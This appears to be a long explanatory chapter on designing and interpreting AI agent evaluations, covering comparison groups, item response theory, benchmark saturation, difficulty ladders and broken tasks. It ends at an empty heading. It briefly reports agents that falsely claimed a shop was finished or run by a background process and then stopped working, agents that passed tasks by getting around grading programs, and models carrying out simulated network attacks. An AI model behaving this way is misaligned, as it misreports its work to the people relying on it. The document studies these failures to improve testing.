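The choice of comparison group can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 supply-desk tasks at a hospital, and the hospital compares it with four groups of people.

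| Comparison group | Tasks completed | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers new to the software | 60 | Better than people |
| The same workers after a day's practice | 80 | As good as people |
| Pharmacists who know medicines but not this desk | 88 | Fails more than one and a half times as often |
| Clerks trained and examined for this desk | 95 | Fails four times as often |

All four comparisons are accurate, and a report could cite any of them simply as "human performance." The pharmacists have more expertise than the clerks, but they don't know where this hospital keeps its stock or whom to call at 03:00. Calling a comparison group "expert" is therefore too vague unless the tester says what its members are expert in.

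Test conditions can change the numbers as much as the choice of people. If the hospital paid office workers a flat fee per task, they would have a reason to hurry, whereas a clerk on a real shift has a reason to check her work, because a mistake could harm a patient and get her fired. METR asked people to work as quickly as possible, which suits measuring time but would be a poor way to measure how accurate people can be.

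The clerks' results also depend on their tools. If they had to work without their reference sheets and couldn't telephone the pharmacist, they might complete 85 tasks instead of 95. Giving people exactly what the agent gets is the right design for comparing abilities. But to decide who should run the desk, the hospital should let each work as they would on an ordinary night, the clerk with her telephone and the agent with its direct connection to the stock database.

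Testers also need to give people and agents the same number of attempts. If a person and an agent each had an 80% chance of success per attempt, reporting pass@3 for the person and a single run for the agent would give them scores of 99% and 80%. Reversing the rule would make the agent look better.

The best comparison group depends on the decision. The hospital is considering replacing its night clerks, so it should measure those clerks on its own scenarios. If the desk instead closed at 22:00 and nurses fetched supplies themselves, the nurses would be the right comparison, and an agent that performed worse than a trained clerk could still be an improvement. For a researcher tracking AI progress over several years, keeping the same comparison group matters more than which group it is.

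The hospital must also measure its clerks on enough tasks. If they complete 36 of 40, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate is about 76% to 97%. An agent with a true rate of 80% might be slightly better than the clerks or much worse, and running the agent a thousand more times would not show which.

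## What a scenario that does not challenge the system can show

If the hospital's clerks complete every scenario and the agent does too, the comparison can't show which of them is better. It also can't show how bad a night would have to get before the agent failed. There is a simple argument behind the NRC's warning against scenarios that can only turn out well:

1. A system's limit is the boundary of the conditions in which it still meets the performance standard.
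2. A scenario that the system is almost certain to pass lies inside that boundary.
3. A pass on such a scenario shows only that the boundary lies further out.
4. Therefore, no number of such passes can show where the boundary is.

Suppose the agent meets the hospital's standard for promptness on 300 quiet nights with 40 orders each. It might stop meeting the standard at 60 orders a night or at 6,000, and the 300 passes are equally consistent with both. Testers would learn more about this limit from a single night with 400 orders than from another 300 nights with 40.

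The argument is sound for a limit of this kind, but uneventful scenarios can still be useful. They can be hard for a particular agent, and the record of a successful run contains more information than the fact that the agent passed.

### How much one pass is worth

Educational testing has a standard way to calculate how much a test item reveals about the person who takes it. The *Rasch model*, named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, places ability and difficulty on one scale. If an agent has ability θ and a scenario has difficulty b, the agent's chance of passing is:

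P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In the Rasch model, an agent has a 50% chance of passing a scenario when its ability equals the scenario's difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7. *Item information* measures how much one result narrows the estimate of ability. In this model it equals P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of passing.

| Chance of passing | Information from one run | Runs that equal one run at 50% |
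|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

Easy scenarios reveal little because agents of different ability get nearly the same results on them. If one agent passes a scenario 50% of the time and a stronger agent passes it 73% of the time, a tester could detect the difference in several dozen runs. On an easier scenario that the weaker agent passes 99% of the time, the same difference in ability would give the stronger agent a pass rate of 99.6%, and detecting that gap would take thousands of runs.

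The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. After 100 runs at a 50% chance of success, the error is 0.2 units. After 100 runs at 99%, it is about 1 unit, so the tester could hardly distinguish the two agents above.

Better writing can't make an easy scenario much more informative. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculates the information an item gives about a model's ability as a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models. The Rasch model is the special case where a is 1. A high value of a helps a lot when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability, but *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that it has only a modest effect when the two are far apart.

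The tasks in *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well agents defend software, still challenge the agents it tests. Eleven agents attempted each of 250 tasks four times, and the paper fits a Rasch model to the results. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77% for the strongest group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the weakest. One run of such a task therefore provides at least 70% of the maximum information a run can give about an agent's ability, whichever group the agent is in. The model also places 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, which leaves room to measure better agents.

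Many other tests are less well matched to current models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 5,255 items and found that many contribute little information about a given model, in part because nearly every model passes the easy ones. When every model passes an item, the estimate of its difficulty tends towards minus infinity, so the results show that the item is easy for these models but not how easy.

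A tester shouldn't choose only the most informative scenarios. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) looked for small sets of programming tasks that would predict an agent's score on a full test. Choosing tasks only for how informative they were tended to select very hard tasks that resembled one another, and the predictions got worse. It therefore kept a range of tasks from easy to hard. The hospital has the same reason to keep some ordinary nights in its test, since most of the agent's work will be on nights like those.

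### What a record without failures shows

Rasch information concerns an agent's position on a scale of ability. The hospital may instead want to know how often the agent will fail, and a record without failures sets an upper bound on that rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%, which for 30 runs is 9.5%.

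| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. To show at this level of confidence that its booking agent meets the 98% standard, the airline would need 149 runs without a failure.

The bound applies only to the kind of scenario the tester ran. Suppose the supply agent gets through 299 ordinary nights without a failure, so its failure rate on ordinary nights is probably below 1%. Deliveries fail on one night in twenty, but none of the 299 runs included a failed delivery. If the agent fails every time a delivery does, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%.

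The hospital could avoid this mistake by drawing nights at random from its records. About fifteen of 300 random nights would include a failed delivery, and the bound would then apply to the whole mix of nights. Random sampling helps much less with rare conditions. If something happens on one night in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 nights will include it.

According to the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a *severe test* if the test would very probably have exposed a flaw in the claim had there been one. Thirty ordinary nights without a failure are a severe test of the claim that the agent fails on fewer than 10% of ordinary nights, because an agent with a 10% failure rate would have had a 96% chance of failing at least once. The same thirty nights don't test the claim that the agent can handle a failed delivery, because an agent that couldn't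 would have produced the same record. Since a scenario can be a severe test of one claim but not another, a tester who reports a clean record should state which claim it supports.

Difficulty alone doesn't make a test severe. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from medical questions that were supposed to require them. The models' scores dropped steeply on questions from the medical journal *NEJM* but stayed about the same on questions from another journal, *JAMA*, which suggests that models could answer many of the *JAMA* questions from the text alone. A good score on the *JAMA* questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images, however much medical knowledge the questions require.

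### How researchers measure saturation

As agents improve, more of the scenarios in a fixed test become easy for them, until the best agents reach the test's ceiling. AI researchers call this *saturation*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, the researchers call this *stagnation*. For instance, models might all be stuck at 40%, and a new kind of model could still score higher.

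Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the gap that chance could produce on a test with n tasks:

- SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- Saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. On a test with 400 tasks, scores of 96% and 94% give an R of 0.29 and an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks they studied, 29 reached at least 0.7.

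That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error would divide by n, but the researchers divide by √n so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. Dividing by n lowers the index in the example above from 0.92 to 0.19, which they would call low. Across their 60 benchmarks, this change mostly preserved the ranking by saturation (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated. The index also doesn't check whether scores are near the ceiling, so a high value could mean that scores have stalled below it.

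Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests tend to be less saturated. Some of this relationship follows from the formula, which gives the same gap more weight when the test is larger. They also found more saturation among benchmarks over five years old (55%) than among those released in the past two years (43%), but the trend was not statistically significant.

Saturation isn't always a problem. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is a valid measure of a task, scores that converge near the top may mean that models have mastered it. The hospital would be happy to see this on ordinary nights, because it wants to know whether an agent meets a standard, and an exam that every competent candidate passes can still screen out incompetent ones. Saturation is a problem when the hospital wants to choose between two agents that both pass, or to find out how much worse a night could get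 before either fails.

When models score near the maximum, a small difference in the total score can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a simple model of this. It assumes that a task best separates the leading models when its difficulty is close to their ability, and separates them less well if it has leaked into their training data. As models improve, the easy tasks stop separating them, and the hardest ones provide most of the remaining information. If every model passes the same 950 of 1,000 tasks, a gap of two percentage points in the total score is a gap of 20 tasks among the other 50.

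A scenario that is too easy can also make an improvement look useless. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested whether AI agents plan better for a user if each of the user's preferences comes with an example of a past decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 0.094, GPT-4o's by 0.029 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 0.002. But Claude already had a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks without the examples. The examples may not help a strong model, or the tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit.

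Shah calculated the smallest effect that each comparison could reliably detect, and describes smaller effects as unresolved rather than absent. But the ceiling distorts that calculation too, because when a model gets full marks on most tasks, its scores hardly vary and the comparison appears very precise. Shah considers the number of perfect scores Claude received more informative than the threshold calculated for it.

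### Why rankings can fail while tasks remain unsolved

Leading agents can become impossible to rank long before they solve every task. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) analysed results from eight benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software. On that benchmark's September 2026 leaderboard, the ten best agents were within 3.6 percentage points of one another, and none of the 45 possible pairs differed significantly. Yet these ten agents together solved only 91% of the tasks, and the top ten in April had each solved between 76% and 80%.

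Grading errors are part of the problem. When other researchers applied stricter tests to the same solutions, 17.7% of the median agent's passes were rejected. The proportion varied between agents by about two points, whereas neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the grades reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbouring agents was mostly noise. More tasks, more runs or better graders would help, and so would reporting groups of tied agents instead of ranks.

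Dong and colleagues found that pass/fail scoring can also hide differences between models that a test is able to detect. They studied ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which there is always room for a better solution. The official score, based on performance in the contests, separates the top ten models into three groups. The researchers then rescored the same runs, counting a run as a pass if the model did at least as well as the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into a single group, although nearly half of all the runs had beaten the median human.

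### Margins and records of successful runs

The results from ALE-Bench weaken the third step of the argument about limits. A pass by itself shows only that the scenario did not reach the agent's limit, but testers can also record the *margin* by which the agent exceeded the standard. Suppose two supply agents must answer every order within 30 minutes. One typically takes two minutes and the other 28. Both pass, but the slower agent is probably much closer to the number of orders at which it would fail.

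For tasks that produce a positive quantity, such as speed, Dong and colleagues propose this score:

Score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the agent's result, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. It has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3, so that one extraordinary result can't dominate the average. Suppose a program takes 80 seconds to run and an expert cuts that to 20, a fourfold gain. An agent that cuts it to 10 seconds achieves an eightfold gain and scores log 8 / log 4, or 1.5. If agents only had to match the expert to pass, this agent would get the same result as one that cut the time to 20 seconds.

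Some existing tests already measure a suitable quantity but don't report it. On 18 of the 89 tasks in the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, the grading program compares a measurement such as running time with a threshold and reports only pass or fail. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks and kept the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude and 1.3-fold for the other two.

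Margins don't always help, however. Over all 13 tasks, they separated only one of the tied pairs, and the evidence for that was borderline. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning work, pass-or-fail scoring still separated the top models. Giving credit for margins blurred the differences because a few extreme results had too much influence. Many jobs also have no natural quantity to measure, such as checking for a second signature for morphine, which is either there or missing.

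Even a large margin doesn't show by itself where the system's limit is. To estimate the limit from the margin, the hospital would have to assume that response times grow steadily as orders increase. But Wang, Bai and colleagues found that agents' success can drop suddenly as tasks get longer. The margin is still a good guide to which scenario to run next.

The record of an agent's actions can provide similar evidence, as Hawk's risky instructions did in the air traffic examination. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such records could also predict how well models would do on harder tasks.

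The researchers recreated saturation using past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They divided model releases into half-year periods and treated a task as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous period had all solved it. They then tried to predict how 16 newer models would do on the remaining, harder tasks, using only records of those models solving saturated tasks. Because every record was a success, the number of correct answers could not be used to distinguish the models.

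The best method was *pairwise judging*, in which a language model compares two records for signs of greater ability. The researchers used older models with known abilities to convert these comparisons into predictions. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Methods that used text features such as length, or that scored one record at a time, did not clearly beat the baseline overall.

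The researchers describe this as a 5.3-fold reduction in error. The typical error fell by less, from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5, which is still substantial. But the baseline was weak because it assumed that every new model was as able as the average older one. A baseline that allowed for the usual progress from one half-year to the next would have been harder to beat. Among individual subjects, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

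The most useful evidence for the judges was how models reasoned and, in cybersecurity, how they used tools. Removing the reasoning from coding records raised the squared error from 0.18 to 0.62. Companies often hide their models' reasoning, but even without it, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models tested in coding.

The method failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. The judges underestimated the five reasoning models in the study by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Underestimates would especially worry a tester looking for dangerous abilities.

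So records of easy successes can contain evidence about harder tasks, and the argument about limits is incomplete if it is based only on counting passes. But the predictions also depended on knowing how older models had done on harder tasks that challenged them. Without those results, the judges could still have ranked the records, but nobody could have turned the rankings into predictions.

### What quiet scenarios can reveal

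The second step of the argument concerns scenarios that the system is almost certain to pass, but testers seldom know in advance which those are. They may call a night easy because it would be easy for a clerk, or because nothing happens in it, but the same night could be hard for the agent.

A failure on a supposedly easy scenario is therefore very informative. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent is sound and a 10% chance that it has a serious fault. A sound agent would pass an ordinary night 99% of the time, and a faulty one would pass 60% of the time. One failure would raise the probability of a serious fault from 10% to 82%, assuming that a flaw in the scenario didn't cause the failure. Ten passes in a row would instead lower it from 10% to less than 0.1%.

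A few ordinary nights are thus a good way to rule out serious faults. This is consistent with the low information in the Rasch table, because the figure of 0.0099 applies when the agent has a 99% chance of passing, and the hospital doesn't know that at the start. After ten passes it can be fairly sure, and the next hundred will add little.

Some faults may appear only when little is going on. On a night with three orders between midnight and 05:00, an agent might reorder stock that nobody needs, telephone the pharmacist every twenty minutes, or write its handover note at 02:00 and stop. A busy night could hide these faults because the agent would always have something to respond to. The Rasch model would not capture this pattern because it ranks scenarios from easy to hard in the same order for every agent, and an agent that copes with busy nights but not quiet ones doesn't fit that order.

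Someone who accepts the argument could reply that a quiet night does challenge an agent that has a real chance of stopping early. This is correct and saves the argument, but it reduces it to the claim that a test can't find a limit it has no chance of reaching, which is much less useful for choosing scenarios. The tester still has to decide which limits to look for, and long, uneventful shifts are an obvious place to look for failures of endurance.

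### A quiet year in a simulated shop

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, October 2026) provides evidence for both sides. It tests seven language models on running a fictional online clothing shop. Customers place orders and return goods, suppliers change their prices, and the agent can take a limited number of actions in each period of simulated time. Eleven scenarios last 30 to 45 days, and most include scripted events, such as a supplier's failure or a sudden, unannounced fall in demand. A twelfth lasts a full year and has no scripted events, although demand still changes with the seasons.

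The score is a weighted sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity

The business part depends on how much the shop's net assets grow, the reliability part on whether the agent ships promptly and refunds properly, and the continuity part on whether it attends every period.

| Model | Average of the eleven short scenarios | Full year |
|---|---|---|
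| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.974 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.966 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.496 |

The first four models' scores span 0.113 points in the short scenarios but only 0.010 in the full year, so the full-year scores barely distinguish them. We would expect this from a scenario that does not challenge the models, but part of the ceiling comes from the scoring. The business part can't exceed 1, however much money the shop makes. Reliability and continuity together contribute at most 0.3, so a score of 0.966 requires a business part of at least 0.95. All four models were therefore at or near the cap, and one shop could have earned much more than another without getting a noticeably higher score.

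Eleven contractors with experience of online retail also ran the same shop in the short scenarios. In the steadiest month, which has only one scripted event, the contractors scored 0.539 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.736. In the scenario with the unannounced fall in demand, the contractors scored 0.753 and DeepSeek scored 0.595. A shop owner who tested only the steady month would have concluded that DeepSeek was clearly the better manager. Each scenario had only three human results, and some came from second attempts, so the exact differences are uncertain.

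Agents also failed in the year-long scenario in ways that they did not in the shorter ones. In one of its nine runs, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the store complete in period 185 of 365 and stopped. In four of nine runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a background process was running the shop and waited instead of acting. Those four runs averaged about 0.1, while its other five averaged 0.799. In the shorter scenarios, every model had an average continuity score of 1.000, but the longest of those scenarios has only 90 periods, so no agent could have reached period 185.

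It isn't clear that the length or the quiet caused these failures, because the year also used a different harness. The short scenarios ran in goose, an open-source harness that kept each run's whole record in the model's context. The year ran in Claude Code, which summarised earlier parts of the record and gave the models more room to reason. Gemini used Claude Code's scheduling tool to wait. The harness may also explain some of the higher scores, and Raghuvanshi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate its effect. Running the short scenarios in Claude Code, and the year both with and without scripted events, would help separate the causes.

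Scenarios without scripted events were not always easy. One of the short scenarios has none, but it gives the agent few actions and little cash. The models' scores in it ranged from 0.513 to 0.754, which is enough to distinguish several of them.

Nine runs are also too few to show how common early stopping is. One stop in nine is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 48%. The four leading models' averages are too high for any of their runs to have stopped halfway, but nine runs without a stop are still compatible with a rate of up to 28%. To show that a model stops early in fewer than 2% of such years, a tester would need 149 runs without a stop. These would cost about $28,000 per model at StoreBench's average of $185 per simulated year.

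## How scenarios are made hard enough, and when failure misleads

Hundreds of ordinary nights can't show the hospital where its supply agent starts to fail, so the testers need harder ones. The difficulty has to come from things that go wrong in the job. If the testers translated the orders into Latin or hid the stock database among ten thousand irrelevant files, the agent might well fail, but clerks never face those problems, so the hospital would learn nothing about how the agent would do in the storeroom.

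### Difficulty that belongs to the job

Tool failures are an obvious way to make a scenario harder. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), a test with adjustable length and difficulty, rejects an agent's tool calls at random, either 10% or 30% of the time. Even the 10% rate noticeably reduced performance on tasks of every length and difficulty. At that rate, an agent that makes twenty calls has an 88% chance of at least one rejection. Retrying usually works, since the chance that the same call fails three times in a row is one in a thousand, so random rejections mainly test whether the agent keeps trying.

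Other failures demand more of the agent. *Bench2Robust* (2026) simulates nine kinds, six of which produce a clear signal, such as a timeout or a server error. In the other three, the tool returns incomplete, outdated or false data without warning, and the agent has to notice the problem. At the supply desk, a tracking page might still show the van on its way an hour after it broke down. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes failures like this, in which the content is wrong, among the failures that earlier tests have neglected. *Bench2Robust* can also block a route for the whole task, so that retrying never helps, much as in the NRC's alternate path tasks.

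Conflicting demands and missing information come from people. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) takes its difficulties from large logs of conversations between users and agents. These difficulties include instructions that leave out a constraint or contradict earlier ones, and users who drift from the original task. The hospital could draw similar difficulties from its incident reports.

Time pressure takes more care to set up for an agent than for a person. A language model can answer in seconds, and no simulated time passes while it works unless the tester advances the clock. The tester could advance it four minutes for each telephone call and one for each database search, so that an agent with a dose due at 03:30 can't check everything. The limit must still leave enough time for a competent clerk to do the task, or the scenario will be impossible.

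Testers can also make late steps depend on early ones. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 32 scenarios, each with one to five tasks in rising order of difficulty. In one, the agent writes a board game and then keeps adding features to its own code. No single addition has to be very hard, because untidy work at the start makes every later task harder. However, a low score on the fifth task may only reflect a failure on the second.

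Real jobs often involve several of these difficulties at once. *DuMateBench* (2026) combines missing information, unstable tools and distracting material in tasks taken from real sessions. Such a test is realistic, but the tester may not know which difficulty caused a failure. A *graded ladder* adds one difficulty at a time to help identify the cause.

| Night | What is new |
|---|---|
| 1 | Forty orders and a normal delivery |
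| 2 | The van breaks down, and the driver reports it |
| 3 | Nobody reports the breakdown, and the tracking page is out of date |
| 4 | The night manager also asks for the reserved vials |
| 5 | The pharmacist also takes twenty minutes to answer the telephone |

An agent that reliably passes the third night and fails the fourth probably has trouble with conflicting orders. The tester can check by sending the manager's message on a night when the van arrives. If the agent then calls the pharmacist as it should, it mishandles the conflict only when it also has a shortage to deal with.

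### Challenging and targeted scenarios

Researchers from Idaho National Laboratory and Norway's Institute for Energy Technology dealt with similar choices when they tested a new digital turbine control system for a US nuclear plant. *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes two principles for designing the scenarios.

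*Scenarios challenging the control room work* put operators in conditions that could expose weaknesses or mental traps. The researchers considered these scenarios necessary because a nuclear plant has duplicate instruments, refined procedures and highly trained operators. A mild problem would rarely get past all of these.

*Targeted scenarios* are short and cover only the work that the new system affects. A real start-up can last for hours, much of it simple or unrelated to the turbine controls. The researchers skipped those parts and started the simulator at defined points in the procedure, such as when operators begin to warm the turbine or connect the generator to the grid. This let observers concentrate on a few tasks and kept later events from influencing their assessments. A targeted scenario can also be challenging, because targeting limits which work the test covers, not how hard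 that work is.

More severe failures did not always make better scenarios. Many failures of the turbine controls would have shut down the turbine or cancelled the task. The operators would have had no use for the new system until someone resolved the cause, so the scenario would have produced less evidence. The crew of four achieved its overall objectives in the scenarios, but the researchers still found problems for the plant to fix, because they also recorded expert observations and interviewed the operators.

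For the supply desk, a targeted scenario could start at 02:15, with the van broken down and only the ten reserved vials left. Each run would take minutes and always reach the night manager's message. However, Chua's agents did worse on subtasks inside whole projects than on the same subtasks alone, so the hospital should confirm a good result by running some full nights too.

### Choosing the next scenario from the last result

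In *adaptive selection*, the tester moves to a harder scenario after a pass and an easier one after a failure. Suppose the hospital varies only the number of orders, starting at 40 and moving in steps of 20. If the agent can handle up to about 200 orders, the test reaches 200 after eight passes and then moves up and down around that number. When the steps up and down are the same size, the test settles near the level where the agent passes half the time, which is also where each run gives the most item information.

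The hospital cares more about the level at which the agent nearly always passes, and unequal steps can find that. If a pass raises the difficulty by u and a failure lowers it by d, the movements balance at the pass rate p where:

p × u = (1 − p) × d

If difficulty drops nine times as much after a failure as it rises after a success, the test settles near a 90% pass rate. For 98%, the drop would have to be 49 times the rise, and failures would be so rare that the test would take a very long time to settle. It is probably better to use equal steps to find roughly where the agent struggles, then spend the remaining runs at a fixed difficulty well below that.

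Adaptive selection works only if the tester has ranked the scenarios correctly by difficulty. Pass rates from earlier agents give a rough ranking. Another clue is how much text an agent writes when it succeeds, measured in *tokens*, or fragments of text. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line tasks, looked at the successful run with the fewest output tokens on each task. The median was 24,829 tokens for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for tasks they passed more often.

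The method also has practical drawbacks. The tester can't choose the next scenario until the current run finishes, which is slow when runs take hours. Two agents may get quite different scenarios, so any comparison between them depends on the difficulty scale. A single faulty scenario can also make the estimate of an agent's ability much too low, because the agent fails it and the test moves to easier scenarios.

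### Measuring progress before completion

A scenario that no agent completes can still distinguish agents if evaluators measure how far each one gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. If AISI had counted only completed attempts, Opus 4.6 and every weaker model would have scored zero.

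Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, but its three complete runs, of 32 steps each, raised its average. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Readers therefore need both the average number of steps and the number of complete runs. The steps may also differ in difficulty, so completing 16 of the 32 could be much more or less than half the work.

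A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts. This apparent doubling could be due to chance, since two versions that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more completions in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The results on AISI's second simulated network are better evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before.

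The earlier checkpoint's failure on that second network is easy to misread. The scenario focuses on industrial control equipment, but the model got stuck in sections with ordinary office computers. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness with industrial equipment. A scenario that started beyond the office computers would have directly tested how well the model handles that equipment.

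AISI expects its undefended networks to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and it plans to add active monitoring and incident response. Many real networks have both, so the change should make the scenarios more realistic as well as harder.

### When every agent fails

At the *floor* of a test, every system gets about the lowest possible score, so the tester can't rank them, just as at the ceiling. The hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) is close to the floor. The test uses projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed, and its hardest public tier has 38 tasks.

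Of the 29 combinations of model and harness tested on this tier, 25 completed none of the 38 tasks and four completed one each (2.6%). The average was below 1%, which people sometimes describe as zero.

Systems that score nearly the same on the hardest tier can perform very differently on easier tasks. Claude Fable 5 in the Claude Code harness and Grok 4.3 in OpenClaw both scored zero on the hardest tier, but on the easiest tier Claude Fable 5 completed 34.3% of tasks and Grok 4.3 completed 6.7%. The four combinations of model and harness with one success on the hardest tier aren't clearly better than the rest, since a system with a true success rate of 5% would complete none of the 38 tasks about one time in seven.

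Partial credit recovers some of the differences between agents. With it, average scores on the hardest tier ranged from 0% to 12.8%. But partial scores can also bunch at zero, because many tasks have a precondition, such as a file that opens without errors, and an agent that misses it gets no credit however good the rest of its work is.

Some designers accept this problem deliberately. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of senior programming work, calculates a partial-credit score, but its leaderboard shows only the share of attempts that met every critical requirement. Sun and colleagues recommend their hardest tier for occasional milestone tests and the easier tiers for routine comparisons, which seems sensible.

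### Faulty scenarios

One failure on an easy night greatly increased the probability that the supply agent had a serious fault, but that calculation assumed the scenario was sound. This assumption needs to be checked when the scenario is hard.

SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can add features to existing software. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers, but in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and 249 were judged broken in that review, or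 34.1%.

OpenAI describes four main faults. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce. Other instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests check too little and accept incomplete work.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. If the broken 30% had all been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original code. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Some required the exact names the original programmer had given to parts of the code.

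As agents improve, faulty tasks account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose 5% of a test's tasks are faulty and can't be solved. If an agent passes 80% of the sound tasks, the faulty ones make up about a fifth of its failures. For a better agent that passes 95% of the sound tasks, the share is about half. Testers who look for tasks that no agent can solve will therefore tend to collect faulty ones.

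Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined this in the production records of Terminal-Bench 3. Of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no honest pass.

| What the evidence showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting around the grading program | 4 |
| Too little evidence that a solution worked | 21 |
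| The author's solution worked and no other disqualifying fault appeared | 78 |

All 125 tasks have a pass rate of 0%, but for different reasons. On one task, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent did any real work. On another, agents failed 33 times although the author's solution worked, and a typical failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens.

The study used three checks that any tester could copy. First, the author's *reference solution* should pass, which proves that the task can be solved. Second, an empty solution should fail. Third, an agent is told to pass by any means, which shows what else the grading program will accept. For 53 of the 78 surviving tasks, the reference solution had run only once, so it may not pass every time.

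A working reference solution also doesn't prove that the agent had a fair chance. Its author may know something the instructions omit, such as the names a test checks for. A stronger check is to have a competent person who didn't write the scenario try to complete it with only the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. In the supply desk scenario, a clerk who tried this would soon find that the pharmacist's telephone number was missing.

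Some scenarios are deliberately unsolvable. The hospital might want to know what the agent does when nobody can supply the antibiotic, in which case the right action is to tell the wards. *Bench2Robust* records which routes remain open, so that testers can tell a recoverable failure from an unsolvable task. It used the unsolvable tasks only for training, because the benchmarks it builds on don't reward an agent for recognising that a task can't succeed. A tester who includes such a scenario has to write a measure that does.

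### Failures that come from the harness

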